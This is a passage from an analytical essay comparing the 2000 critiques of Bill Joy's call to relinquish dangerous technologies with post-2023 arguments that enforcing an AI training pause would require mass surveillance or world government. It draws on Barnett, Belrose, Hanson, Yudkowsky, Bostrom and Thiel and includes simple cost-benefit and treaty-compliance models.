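The next step in the argument is that falling training costs would eventually bring back the reach argument. Joy himself had said that the dangerous work would need only knowledge and common materials, so his critics could start from that premise. In 2023, only a handful of companies could train the largest AI models, so there was no reason to watch everyone. Barnett expected this to change. He estimated that it should eventually be possible to train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million at 2023 prices. He based the figure on an estimate of the brain's computing power, apparently multiplying about 10¹⁵ operations a second by the roughly thirty years a person takes to become an expert.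 GPT-4 had taken more than ten times as many operations to train and still fell short of doing nearly all intellectual work, so the figure describes what better methods might one day achieve.

The price of computation had halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If governments raised the price of chips by 1000%, or elevenfold, through an international ban, about three and a half halvings would undo the increase. That would take seven to ten years, so Barnett put the ban's effect at about a decade. Methods were improving faster than prices were falling. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had estimated, with wide uncertainty, that the computation needed for a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, better methods would cancel an elevenfold price rise in less than three years, and in ten years they would cut the cost of a $1 million training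 run to about $100. Nobody can be confident that a rate from image recognition applies to human-level AI, or that it would hold for decades.

The argument about free speech comes from this second trend. A government can slow the improvement of chips by controlling factories, but better methods mostly come from small experiments and papers that researchers post online. Barnett argued that to stop this research, governments would need "an unprecedented global monitoring apparatus" and a police force that suppresses what people ordinarily consider free speech.

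In 2000 critics also complained about lost freedom of research, but Joy had openly asked for limits on the pursuit of knowledge, which the 2023 letter did not do. Barnett added the argument that a ban on large training runs would eventually lead to such limits, whatever its supporters intended. The draft treaty MIRI published in 2025 partly supports him, since it would prohibit some AI research as well as large training runs.

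Instead of policing research, governments could let researchers publish and keep lowering the limit on computation, as Yudkowsky had proposed. But if the required computation halves every nine months, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁰ within ten years to remain equally strict, and a single H100 can perform that many in little more than a day. On Barnett's figures, a government would therefore have to inspect either papers or ordinary computers to keep its ban from failing.

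Barnett therefore concluded that a global police state is plausibly the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he admitted that this was uncertain and depended on how well humanity can coordinate. As an illustration of what such a state might do, he quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario in which every citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones. He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause. East Germans still vote differently from West Germans decades after reunification, and a society policed for a generation to enforce an AI pause might likewise stay distrustful and corrupt after the policing ended.

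Barnett made clear that pause advocates need not want any of this, but claimed that their policy would fail in the long run without it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, later made a related complaint about the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. According to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he objected that any workable version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign".

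The long bans on Barnett's own list are the most awkward cases for his argument. Countries have kept up their bans on human cloning, for example, without tagging their citizens. When a commenter suggested that a similar taboo might form around AI, Barnett agreed that such a taboo could halt development for decades without a world government, but thought this improbable. Several rich companies were already trying to build human-level AI, and he doubted that as many had ever tried to clone humans. By his estimate, cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, and each further clone takes more work, whereas an AI only has to be trained once and can then be copied. People also use AI chips for video games, which nobody objects to, and few people feel the disgust for a chatbot that they feel for a cloned child.

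These are good reasons to expect a weaker taboo. But they change the claim from what a long pause requires to how people will probably feel, and feelings about AI could shift a great deal after a disaster. Another commenter guessed that AI might remain at its 2030 level until 2230 mainly through strong norms, together with laws and monitoring aimed at specialised hardware.

### Belrose's two-part objection

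Belrose opposed a pause for two independent reasons. She thought it unlikely that anyone could establish a global pause that did what its advocates wanted. If someone did, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. She relied mostly on Barnett for the second point, so her own contribution is largely the first.

Her case against a global pause was that every country could expect large economic and military gains from staying out, or from signing and cheating. A pause would increase those gains by leaving fewer rivals. She did not think the ban on chemical weapons was an encouraging precedent, since she expected AI to be far more useful than chemical weapons and probably more powerful than nuclear ones. Governments would also have to convince one another that the danger was real, and the public in China, for example, was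 among the most optimistic about AI.

She therefore expected a pause only in some Western countries. Illegal laboratories would appear there and rent computers abroad over the internet. The researchers who cared least about safety would go to work for foreign laboratories, possibly without leaving home. Countries in the pause would be tempted to go to war with those outside it before the outsiders got too far ahead, a point for which she quoted Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes.

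Belrose's argument updates the claim that bans drive work underground, since his outlaws can rent their equipment from a country where it is legal. But that equipment is in large data centres, which are much easier to find than a basement. Others have repeated the older version. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* adapts a familiar slogan about guns to artificial superintelligence (ASI): "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it".

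Belrose separated the two cases, which avoided the confusion of those critics of Joy who had expected repression and failure together. She could say that a weak pause fails and a strong one is tyrannical. But many possible pauses lie between these extremes. If a pause held among the main countries for three years and then broke down, someone who wanted three more years of safety research would consider it a success, even though it had not stopped AI for good.

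One commenter on Barnett's essay agreed that an indefinite pause was the wrong aim, but thought that most of the benefit of campaigning for a pause came from other outcomes. Even if a permanent pause did require totalitarianism, he added, people and states would almost certainly give up the pause first. Barnett replied that totalitarianism is not unusual. About 26% of the world's people live in closed autocracies, and totalitarian governments ruled Germany, the Soviet Union and China in the last century. That answers the suggestion that such a regime is far-fetched, but none of these regimes arose from a ban on a technology, and the commenter's point was that voters and governments would foresee that outcome and refuse to accept it.

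### Control over which machine minds may exist

Three months before this debate, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, raised a different danger in reply to a post that denied anyone was proposing a global surveillance state. The post cited a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for verifying large training runs without exposing what companies do with their chips. The commenter pointed out that Shavit had described a set of unsolved problems, not a finished system.

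Monitoring data centres works only as long as people need them to train models, and researchers were already trying to train models on scattered computers connected over the internet. If they succeeded, he expected governments that had adopted such a plan to make the monitoring more invasive rather than stop it. He also doubted that a government would choose the version that best protected privacy, even if engineers could build it, and said that people should judge the plan by the system they would actually get.

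His last point had no close equivalent in Barnett's essay. He argued that if AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, so that nobody can act effectively without access to one, a government that decides which systems above a certain level may exist will control the most important resource on earth. He wrote that the plan would give a government much of the machinery it needs "to prohibit minds it dislikes". He allowed that the plan might still be necessary to avoid a worse danger, but wanted people to admit that it would give governments this power.

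Vinge made a similar point in 2000 when he warned about enforcers who keep the forbidden technology. The comment goes further because it concerns what everyone else may use. A state that bans nanomachines deprives people of a tool, but one that chooses among AI systems may also influence what people read, what advice they get and which opinions a machine will help them express.

How serious this is depends on the kind of ban. A flat limit on computation gives officials little chance to favour one system over another, since every model above the limit is illegal whatever its opinions. They have many more chances under a licensing system or a ban that exempts the state. Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, thought governments would want such an exemption. He expected them to regulate private companies while racing to put AI into their own armed forces, much as they had restricted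 civilian nuclear power and built nuclear weapons. In a discussion under his post, one participant warned that the proposed rules amounted to a selective pause of this kind, which would let the most powerful organisations carry on. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, answered that most people campaigning for a pause wanted to stop precisely those organisations. He shared the fear about the milder rules under discussion, which he thought big companies could easily bend in their favour.

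Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt governments and militaries makes his proposed ban harder to agree on, but it removes the most obvious way for an enforcer to benefit from the ban, which is to train AI systems that it forbids others to train.

### Hanson on regulators that keep growing

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* (2026), but he based his argument on how regulatory agencies behave and did not predict a police state. He considered the word "pause" misleading because he saw little reason to think that researchers were close to a breakthrough in controlling AI. If the rules last as long as regulators say they are worried, that could be a long time.

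Advocates usually propose regulating a few leading companies, and some think a treaty between the United States and China would be enough. Hanson replied that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions had fallen about tenfold a year over the previous four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. To keep the same abilities under control, regulators would have to cover more companies and countries every year, and then more kinds of chips.

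He considered a solution in which regulators cover only the most powerful systems at any given time and leave the rest unregulated as the frontier advances. This works if the frontier keeps advancing, but if the rules hold it back, other organisations catch up and the regulator has to supervise more of them anyway.

Hanson's figure measures the price of using AI, while most pause proposals limit training. The two are connected, because cheap models often get part of their ability from training on the answers of larger ones. A ban on larger models would cut off that training material, and the price of a given ability would probably fall more slowly than it did in a free market.

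He also argued that there is no natural line between AI and other software, and that agencies tend to expand even when neither the technology nor public opinion changes. He saw a real risk that an AI regulator would end up covering most computer software and hardware. He thought even a fairly mild regime would in effect require a world government, since many countries would soon have to obey it. When a reader pointed out that the world had largely controlled nuclear weapons without one, he answered that the ability and materials to make them had always been far scarcer than those for AI.

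In a note added on 9 September, Hanson observed that people mostly learn to control things by working with examples, so it is hard to learn to control powerful AI while preventing it from existing. Belrose had made the same point at greater length. She argued that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and their theories had achieved very little. She thought safety research and research on making AI more capable were almost inseparable.

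If that is right, it makes the permanence problem worse, because a pause would delay the knowledge that governments are waiting for before they end it. The problem is smaller if the limit is set near the level of existing models, which researchers could keep studying. One participant in the 2023 debate compared such a limit to banning nuclear tests while allowing laboratory experiments. Whether that research would be enough depends on whether the dangerous behaviour appears in weaker systems first, and people who favour a pause disagree about that.

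### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Joy's critics rarely asked whether tyranny would be worse than the disaster he feared. Participants in the AI debate have addressed this question more directly, partly because many of them count permanent tyranny as an existential risk, meaning an event that kills humanity or ruins its future for good, and so weigh it against extinction.

In the comments under Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo used this to explain why people who worry about AI no longer agree on policy. Some put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80% or more and others at about 10%. He thought the regulation that would satisfy the first group had a significant chance of itself causing an existential disaster, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe.

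The case for a ban depends partly on how likely an AI catastrophe is without one. Suppose a ban lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *t*, and that tyranny is *w* times as bad as the catastrophe. Considering only these two effects, the ban is worth having if *d* > *w* × *t*. Since *d* can't be larger than the original risk of catastrophe, someone who puts that risk at 10% and thinks the two outcomes equally bad must reject any ban that adds ten percentage points or more to the risk of tyranny. Someone who puts it at 80% might still accept such a ban. Ngo said he did not know how large the added risk of tyranny was.

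Kokotajlo and the computer scientist Wei Dai questioned whether *t* is positive. Kokotajlo supported some kinds of regulation partly because he expected them to reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Dai, who said he had arguably lived under totalitarianism, thought advanced AI would make it more likely and wanted a pause partly to gain time to prevent that. Critics of a pause have not given this enough attention. They tend to compare a world under an AI police force with today's free societies, but the relevant comparison is with a world without a pause, where governments and companies have extremely capable AI.

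Participants also disagreed about *w*. One considered extinction preferable to a stagnant totalitarian state. Another asked whether modern tyranny would be permanent, and reported a view that the Soviet Union collapsed with the technology of the 1970s but would have survived with the computers of 2020. Dai thought this was speculation, since China still has a market economy and nobody seemed to be trying to plan an economy by computer. The case for treating tyranny as an existential risk depends mostly on the claim that it would be permanent, and nobody in the exchange had a detailed argument for that claim.

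Barnett accepted that a police state would be the lesser evil if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. He thought the evidence in 2023 was far from showing this, partly because GPT-4 seemed to grasp the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. Much stronger systems have since replaced GPT-4, and this part of his case is now more dated than the rest. He also recalled that Bertrand Russell, a famous pacifist, had argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack unless it accepted a world government, because he was wrongly certain that the alternative was nuclear annihilation.

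Kokotajlo guessed that a one-year pause just as human-level AI arrived would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. If that is even roughly correct, campaigners can ask for much less than the decades of enforcement on which Barnett's argument depends.

### What changed between the two debates

Kurzweil claimed that nearly all technology would have to go, but hardly anyone now says this about AI. A limit on training runs leaves medicine, chemistry and most software as they are. Hanson comes closest, but he expects regulators to supervise most of computing, not to abolish it. Critics still make a narrower inseparability argument, that AI chips also run video games and that safety researchers need powerful models to study.

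Joy's relinquishment proposal in 2000 had no end date, so permanence was already implicit. After 2023, critics added the claims that even a six-month pause could become permanent and that safety might be impossible to establish during the pause. The concern about access to AI is the most original of the later arguments, because it would apply even if enforcement required no surveillance of private citizens.

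| Argument | Against Joy, 2000–2001 | Against AI moratoria, since 2023 | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | Anyone with a computer and common materials could do the work, so inspectors must watch every basement (Postrel, Gilder and Vigilante) | Few can train the largest models now, but falling costs will let many do so later (Barnett, Hanson) | Mass surveillance becomes a prediction about later decades |
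| Inseparability | A ban must spread to nearly all technology (Kurzweil) | A ban spreads to general computing (Hanson) and holds back safety research (Belrose) | Much narrower |
| World government | A repressive state will take the lead if others stop (Drexler, More) | Any country that defects could become immensely rich (Barnett) | Similar logic, with more emphasis on wealth |
| Abuse of power | Enforcers may keep the forbidden technology for themselves (Vinge) | Governments decide which machine minds people may use (LessWrong comment) | Control over access to AI is new |
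| Permanence | Relinquishment has no end date, so neither do the enforcers' powers | A temporary pause gets extended because nobody can prove AI safe (Barnett) | Now applies to short pauses too |
| Freedom of research | Joy asks outright for limits on knowledge (More, Trei) | A ban on training ends in the policing of papers and small experiments (Barnett) | Now a predicted side effect |
| Work goes underground | Less responsible people carry on in secret (Kurzweil, Gilmore) | Illegal laboratories rent computers abroad (Belrose) | Outlaws depend on large data centres |

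## Who carried the objection forward, and who changed position

An argument can reappear after twenty years because the same person is still making it, a later writer borrowed it, or people facing similar proposals thought of it separately. Kurzweil and More opposed Joy in 2000 and have since opposed restrictions on AI, though they have not always repeated the charge of totalitarianism. Yudkowsky also opposed Joy but now wants something close to what Joy proposed. Later writers have borrowed mainly from Bostrom, who in 2019 described the surveillance that a sufficiently dangerous invention might require.

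### Kurzweil and More

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter of March 2023, and he explained why that April in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models* (Kurzweil, 2023). He called the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" too vague to be practical. He expected companies and countries that agreed to a pause to fall far behind those that refused, and he did not want to hold up work in medicine, education and renewable energy. He thought there was "a more tailored way" to deal with the signatories' safety concerns.

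Much of this goes back to Kurzweil's dispute with Joy. He had complained then about the harm to sick people, and the tailored approach sounds like fine-grained relinquishment under another name. But the statement doesn't mention the "totalitarian system" he had warned about in 2001. It is too short for the omission to prove much about his general views. Still, the omission is consistent with what he said in 2001, when he reserved the charge for an attempt to give up nearly all technology, which is far broader than a six-month halt at a handful of companies.

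In 2023, More published an essay that set the "existential opportunity" of advanced AI against its risks. The futurist David Wood thought it left readers with only two choices, stopping AI or rushing ahead. In a reply posted under Wood's *The rise of AI* (2023), More pointed out that his essay had recommended several measures that would slow AI down, such as holding its makers and users liable for harm, with product recalls and insurance. He wanted to avoid a central Department of AI. He argued that such agencies nearly always regulate harmfully, because of their own incentives and because industries capture them, and he gave American nuclear regulation as the classic case.

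This complaint is much milder than the one he made in 2000, and it resembles Hanson's worry about agencies that keep growing. Wood had distinguished local harm, which people can learn from, from global ruin, which calls for more caution in advance. Liability works well for local harm but not for global ruin, because no court could compensate anyone afterward.

By January 2026 More was again warning about authoritarian rule. He, Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More joined a discussion at an event held by Humanity Plus, a transhumanist organisation. According to *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the discussion, More argued that actually preventing AI development would require a "global authoritarian regime", which would itself be an existential threat to human freedom. He also said that blocking AI would cause deaths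 too, since AI might cure ageing. He had made both points in his reply to Joy.

His two recent positions probably differ more because he faced different opponents than because he changed his mind. In 2023 he was arguing about regulation in general, whereas in 2026 his opponent wanted a worldwide ban. When Vita-More asked Yudkowsky how he would deal with a country that broke such a ban, Yudkowsky returned to his idea of airstrikes, this time with the United States and China bombing data centres in North Korea. That prospect is frightening, but it differs from More's because it involves force between governments and needs no surveillance of ordinary people, provided that nobody can build dangerous AI without a data centre large enough to find.

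### Yudkowsky's reversal

In 2001 Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, and wanted to build superhuman AI soon after computers were powerful enough. His plan, which he called Friendly AI, was to design it to be benevolent from the beginning. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the plan at book length and rejected both regulation and relinquishment.

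He began his case against relinquishment with Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to decide not to develop AI, he wrote, it could more easily decide to end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a ban. Computers would still get faster, bringing AI within reach of countries outside the ban, then of smaller groups, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement". He asked anyone who hoped to halt the progress of computing to try something easier first, such as ridding the world of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

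He also thought a failed attempt would do harm. A ban would drive AI projects out of public view and give the lead to countries and groups that were less likely to care about making AI friendly. It would also slow AI research more than it slowed progress in computer hardware, and he wanted Friendly AI to keep pace with hardware. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, a 2001 mailing-list post, he accused Joy of treating a 60% risk of extinction and a 20% risk as "identical total disasters". He argued that someone who makes this mistake will refuse a smaller risk even when refusing it leads to a larger one.

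Postrel and Yudkowsky both pictured someone working in a basement. Postrel asked how many basements the government would have to watch, while Yudkowsky concluded only that the ban would fail, which is not the totalitarianism objection. He came closest to the worry about power when he discussed regulation. He remarked that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" tends to work badly as a social process because it breaks down as soon as a second person says the same thing.

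His main objection to regulation was practical, because he did not believe anyone could write a law that a court could check and that would also guarantee a friendly AI. He compared it to a law requiring well-organised code, under which programmers who did not understand the idea would write code that only looked well organised. Two years later he was still challenging supporters of regulation to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds. Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quoted the challenge and admitted that he did not have all the answers. Hibbard supported regulation because of how likely he thought unsafe AI was without it.

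Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to cap computing power meets the first half of his own challenge, because the cap is specific and an inspector can check it without understanding how an AI thinks. He could propose it because he now wanted the law to stop anyone from building AI. The regulation he discussed in 2001 had to ensure that AI would be safe, which meant writing down what safe AI looks like.

He had also lost faith in the alternative. According to Stellar Moments, he recalled at the 2026 discussion that Friendly AI was supposed to have a clean design that its makers understood. The field instead adopted "black box" methods, which produce systems whose inner workings nobody can read, and he expects any superintelligence built that way to end in disaster. Watching how people handled these systems made him more pessimistic even about cleaner designs. In 2001 he considered delay dangerous because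 he thought he knew roughly how to reduce the risk and feared that others would build superintelligence first. Who builds it first matters much less if every project is likely to kill everyone.

This explains why Yudkowsky came to want a ban, but it does not show that a ban would work. His old argument about ever cheaper computing is close to the one Barnett used in 2023 against an indefinite pause. Yudkowsky has responded by going beyond the falling cap he proposed in 2023. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that nations should also ban research into better AI algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. Yudkowsky now agrees with Joy's earlier call to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

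### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Between the two debates, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gave the fullest treatment of what it would take to police a dangerous technology. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thought humanity had avoided a black one mostly by luck.

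As an illustration, Bostrom imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The government might ban research in nuclear physics, but physicists would guess the reason and someone would publish it. After a few cities had burned, the government might try to confiscate glass and batteries, using informers, frequent raids on homes, and on-the-spot executions of people who kept them. Bostrom called this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb.

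Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no authority can reliably settle the most dangerous disputes between states, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defined devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

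Bostrom found the idea of giving up technology in general "exceedingly unpromising". It would mean stopping inventive work almost everywhere, and he considered the resulting permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. He did want to give up some particularly dangerous research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and to speed up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. But such measures cover only the dangers people have foreseen. He also saw little hope in changing people's motives, since a single determined person might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

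The two general remedies left were extremely effective preventive policing, to stop individuals and small groups, and strong global governance, to stop states. Some black balls call for only one of them. A country needs to police its own people if anyone can destroy a city. But better domestic policing does little when a few powerful states gain by striking first or racing ahead, and those states need some authority or agreement that can restrain them. Bostrom put an unsafe race to build superintelligence in this second group.

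For the first kind, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI looks for suspicious movements and objects. If it finds any, a "freedom officer" in a monitoring station examines the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. In a note, he explained that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have.

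He thought monitoring everyone on Earth might soon be affordable. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output, and he expected savings on ordinary crime to repay it. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been nearly $1.1 trillion, which is below 1% of output only after adjusting for price differences between countries. He thought falling costs might bring the price down to $140, but he did not try to estimate what the system would have cost at the time.

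Joy's critics said that giving up a technology would require total surveillance, and most concluded that people should not give it up. Bostrom, by contrast, presented surveillance mainly as an alternative to giving up technology. With preventive policing and global governance in place, he wrote, it would be safe "to continue scientific and technological development" even in a vulnerable world. If he is right, continuing to develop technology, as most of the critics preferred, also requires mass surveillance.

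He regarded the hypothesis as an open question, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it was false. He said almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government because he considered them well known, and he declined to judge whether the benefits outweighed them. He did mention, among other drawbacks, that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a captured world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

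The hardest of these problems is timing. A dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, so a government would have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. Bostrom called this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepted that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to use it. He suggested that several independent parties should have to give permission before the system could operate. He also argued that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a crisis. That may be true in some cases, but the argument is dangerous to rely on because it could justify almost any surveillance programme for which someone can imagine a worse alternative.

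### What later critics took from Bostrom

Barnett quoted Bostrom's freedom tag but used it for a different purpose. In the 2019 paper, the tag protects a world where everyone already has access to a catastrophic technology. Barnett used it to illustrate how a state might keep AI from being developed at all. The comparison works only if training becomes cheap enough for individuals, as Barnett predicted. As long as dangerous AI needs the resources of a large company or a state, it belongs with Bostrom's other kind of case, for which he did not prescribe freedom tags.

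The investor Peter Thiel, who cofounded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, also discussed Bostrom's paper in an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution. The interviewer, Peter Robinson, read him a passage calling for effective global governance. Thiel replied that the argument, followed through, means someone has to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop people from programming dangerous AI. He compared a world state to an East Germany that no one could escape, and feared that no outside power would be left to check it.

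Thiel put this in religious terms. He discussed two early twentieth-century novels, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which the Antichrist takes over the world, though neither explains convincingly how. Thiel proposed that the Antichrist would do it by talking constantly about Armageddon, because people who fear nuclear war, pandemics or AI badly enough will accept a world government that promises "peace and safety". He thought this danger deserved more attention than Armageddon because "no one's worried about it". But in the AI risk debate, Barnett and Belrose had publicly warned about it for much of September 2023.

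Peter Thiel gave lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", saying they "argue for world government to stop science".

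This is a poor description of Bostrom. His 2019 paper gives reasons in favour of stronger global governance but does not recommend it on balance, and it treats an end to scientific progress as a catastrophe. In the interview, Thiel also attributed to Bostrom the idea of forcing people to hold less diverse views. Bostrom did consider changing people's motives, but he thought it would be hard and would offer only very partial protection. Thiel's description fits Yudkowsky somewhat better, who does want to halt one field of research worldwide.

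In 2026 Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the theory in an essay for *First Things*, a conservative religious magazine. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes their Antichrist as a kindly administrator who speaks of safety and ethics and uses existential risks to justify sweeping powers. In their theory, climate activists and AI safety researchers unknowingly help him by building the treaties, regulations and AI moratoria he will need.

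Lichtenberg replies that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. Palantir benefits from weak oversight of surveillance technology, and Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies. Lichtenberg accepts that the theology may be sincere but objects that it prevents debate, because nobody can discuss the details of a regulation in good faith with people they regard as servants of the Antichrist.

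Thiel's stake is a good reason to check his claims carefully, but it cannot show that they are false. His interests may also conflict, because a government that wanted to monitor every keystroke would need software of the kind Palantir sells. The weaker part of his case is the claim that stopping AI would require watching everyone. He stated it in one sentence and, unlike Barnett, did not explain why a government could not watch data centres instead.

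### How far back the borrowing goes

There is direct evidence that Barnett and Thiel drew on Bostrom, since one quoted him and the other answered a passage from his paper. The evidence linking Bostrom to the 2000 debate is weaker. He very probably knew Joy's essay, because he had been publishing on existential risk since 2002 and headed one part of his paper "Technological relinquishment", which was Joy's word. But his reference list includes neither Joy nor the critics who accused Joy of totalitarianism.

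Bostrom's paper does cite *Engines of Creation*, and he thanked Drexler for comments on the paper, so it has a documented connection to the earliest version of the objection. That connection does not run through Postrel, Kurzweil or More. It shows only that Bostrom knew Drexler and his book, not that he got the idea of universal surveillance from Drexler's remark about totalitarian policing.

Many of the participants also belonged to the same small circle. Yudkowsky posted about Joy on the mailing list of the Extropians, More's group. Sandberg commented on both of Bostrom's papers and debated More and Yudkowsky in 2026. People in such a circle can pick up an argument in conversation without ever citing its source.

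It is just as plausible that later critics came up with much of the rest independently. The reach argument is quick to work out for anyone who accepts its premises. Barnett could have reached his conclusion from the falling price of computation without reading about Joy. The resemblance between the two debates therefore strongly suggests that their premises are similar, but it is only weak evidence that the later critics learned from the earlier ones.

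### Bostrom on pausing AI

Bostrom's recent work supports long delays less than a reader of his 2019 paper might expect. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people alive today should want superintelligence if they care about the length and quality of their own lives. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%.

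The choice is less stark if people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, though about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. In the basic model, if research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, that would take a little over nine years. Bostrom finds that most of the best delays are roughly this long or shorter. Very long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

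He then lists ways a pause could go wrong, many of them familiar from 2000 and 2023, such as work moving underground and a brief moratorium becoming permanent. The list includes the totalitarianism objection, which he covers in two short sentences without assigning it a probability.

His comparison of different kinds of pause is more useful, because the risk varies a good deal between them:

- A leading company could use up its own lead on extra safety work. This needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up, but leads are now only a few months long.
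- One government could impose a moratorium. That brings a greater risk of bureaucracy, of military projects behind closed doors, and of a ban that lasts too long.
- Countries could agree on a prohibition. If it covered every new frontier system and had effective verification, it might avoid secret military projects, but Bostrom sees "some risk" that the enforcement regime would eventually lead to global totalitarianism. With loose enforcement, the least cooperative states would carry on.

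He is more hopeful about a limited agreement in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that their biggest AI centres are idle. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because he expects a pause to do the most good late, once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can test it before using it widely.

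This is a change of emphasis more than a reversal. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an earlier interview, reports that Bostrom already thought it would be tragic never to build such AI and regretted having focused only on the risks. The 2019 paper had also rejected a general halt to technology. If the two papers disagree at all, it is about how readily to accept a powerful system of control, and they consider different cases. In 2019 he asked what might be worth accepting to prevent the devastation of civilisation, and in 2026 he listed the side effects of one policy.

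The mathematician Olle Häggström strongly disagrees with Bostrom's later paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The paper's result depends heavily on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people already alive, and in a note to the forum version he stresses that he has left out other important considerations, including how to minimise existential risk. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations much weight could accept a far longer delay, and might tolerate a more intrusive system to enforce it, though a permanent tyranny would harm future people too.

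## Whether a worldwide ban needs a world government

Drexler, Barnett and Thiel all thought that a ban on a dangerous technology would have to bind every country, and that this would probably take a world government or something close to one. The second claim doesn't automatically follow from the first, because different bodies can write the rules, check whether countries follow them, and punish those that don't. A world government would do all three itself. Under most arms-control treaties, governments negotiate the rules, a small agency without soldiers checks compliance, and each government decides for itself how to respond to violations.

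### A ban that fails or a ban that tyrannises

Critics in both debates argue that a ban would either fail because enforcement is too weak or work only through tyranny. Gilmore expected a single ban to bring both failure and tyranny, while Belrose expected failure from one ban and tyranny from another.

A ban works only if enforcement reaches some minimum level, *W*, and a free society can tolerate enforcement only up to some maximum level, *T*. If *W* is higher than *T*, the critics are right, because every level of enforcement is too weak to work or oppressive. Levels between *T* and *W* are both, and Gilmore's comparison with the drug war fits this range. If *W* is lower than *T*, enforcement between the two levels works without tyranny.

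*W* depends on what counts as working. Joy's ban had to stop everyone, because a single plague could be catastrophic. A pause meant to buy time for safety research can still work despite a few small illegal projects, provided none of them catches up with the leading laboratories. Barnett in effect argued that *W* rises every year as training gets cheaper, so a pause that begins at a tolerable setting could later need an intolerable one.

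Between countries, stricter enforcement means sanctions, threats and perhaps war. The claim that these would lead to tyranny needs a further argument, for example that the country making the threats would end up ruling the others.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a government would gain *G* by secretly breaking a ban, has a chance *p* of getting caught, and would lose *L* if caught. If detection comes early enough to stop the project, a government that is caught loses *L* and gains nothing, so the average gain from cheating is (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*. To make that average negative, a treaty has to keep *p* above *G* / (*G* + *L*).

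If the others find out only after the project has succeeded, the cheat keeps the gain and also suffers the penalty. To deter cheating, *p* then has to be greater than *G* / *L*, which is impossible if the gain is larger than the penalty.
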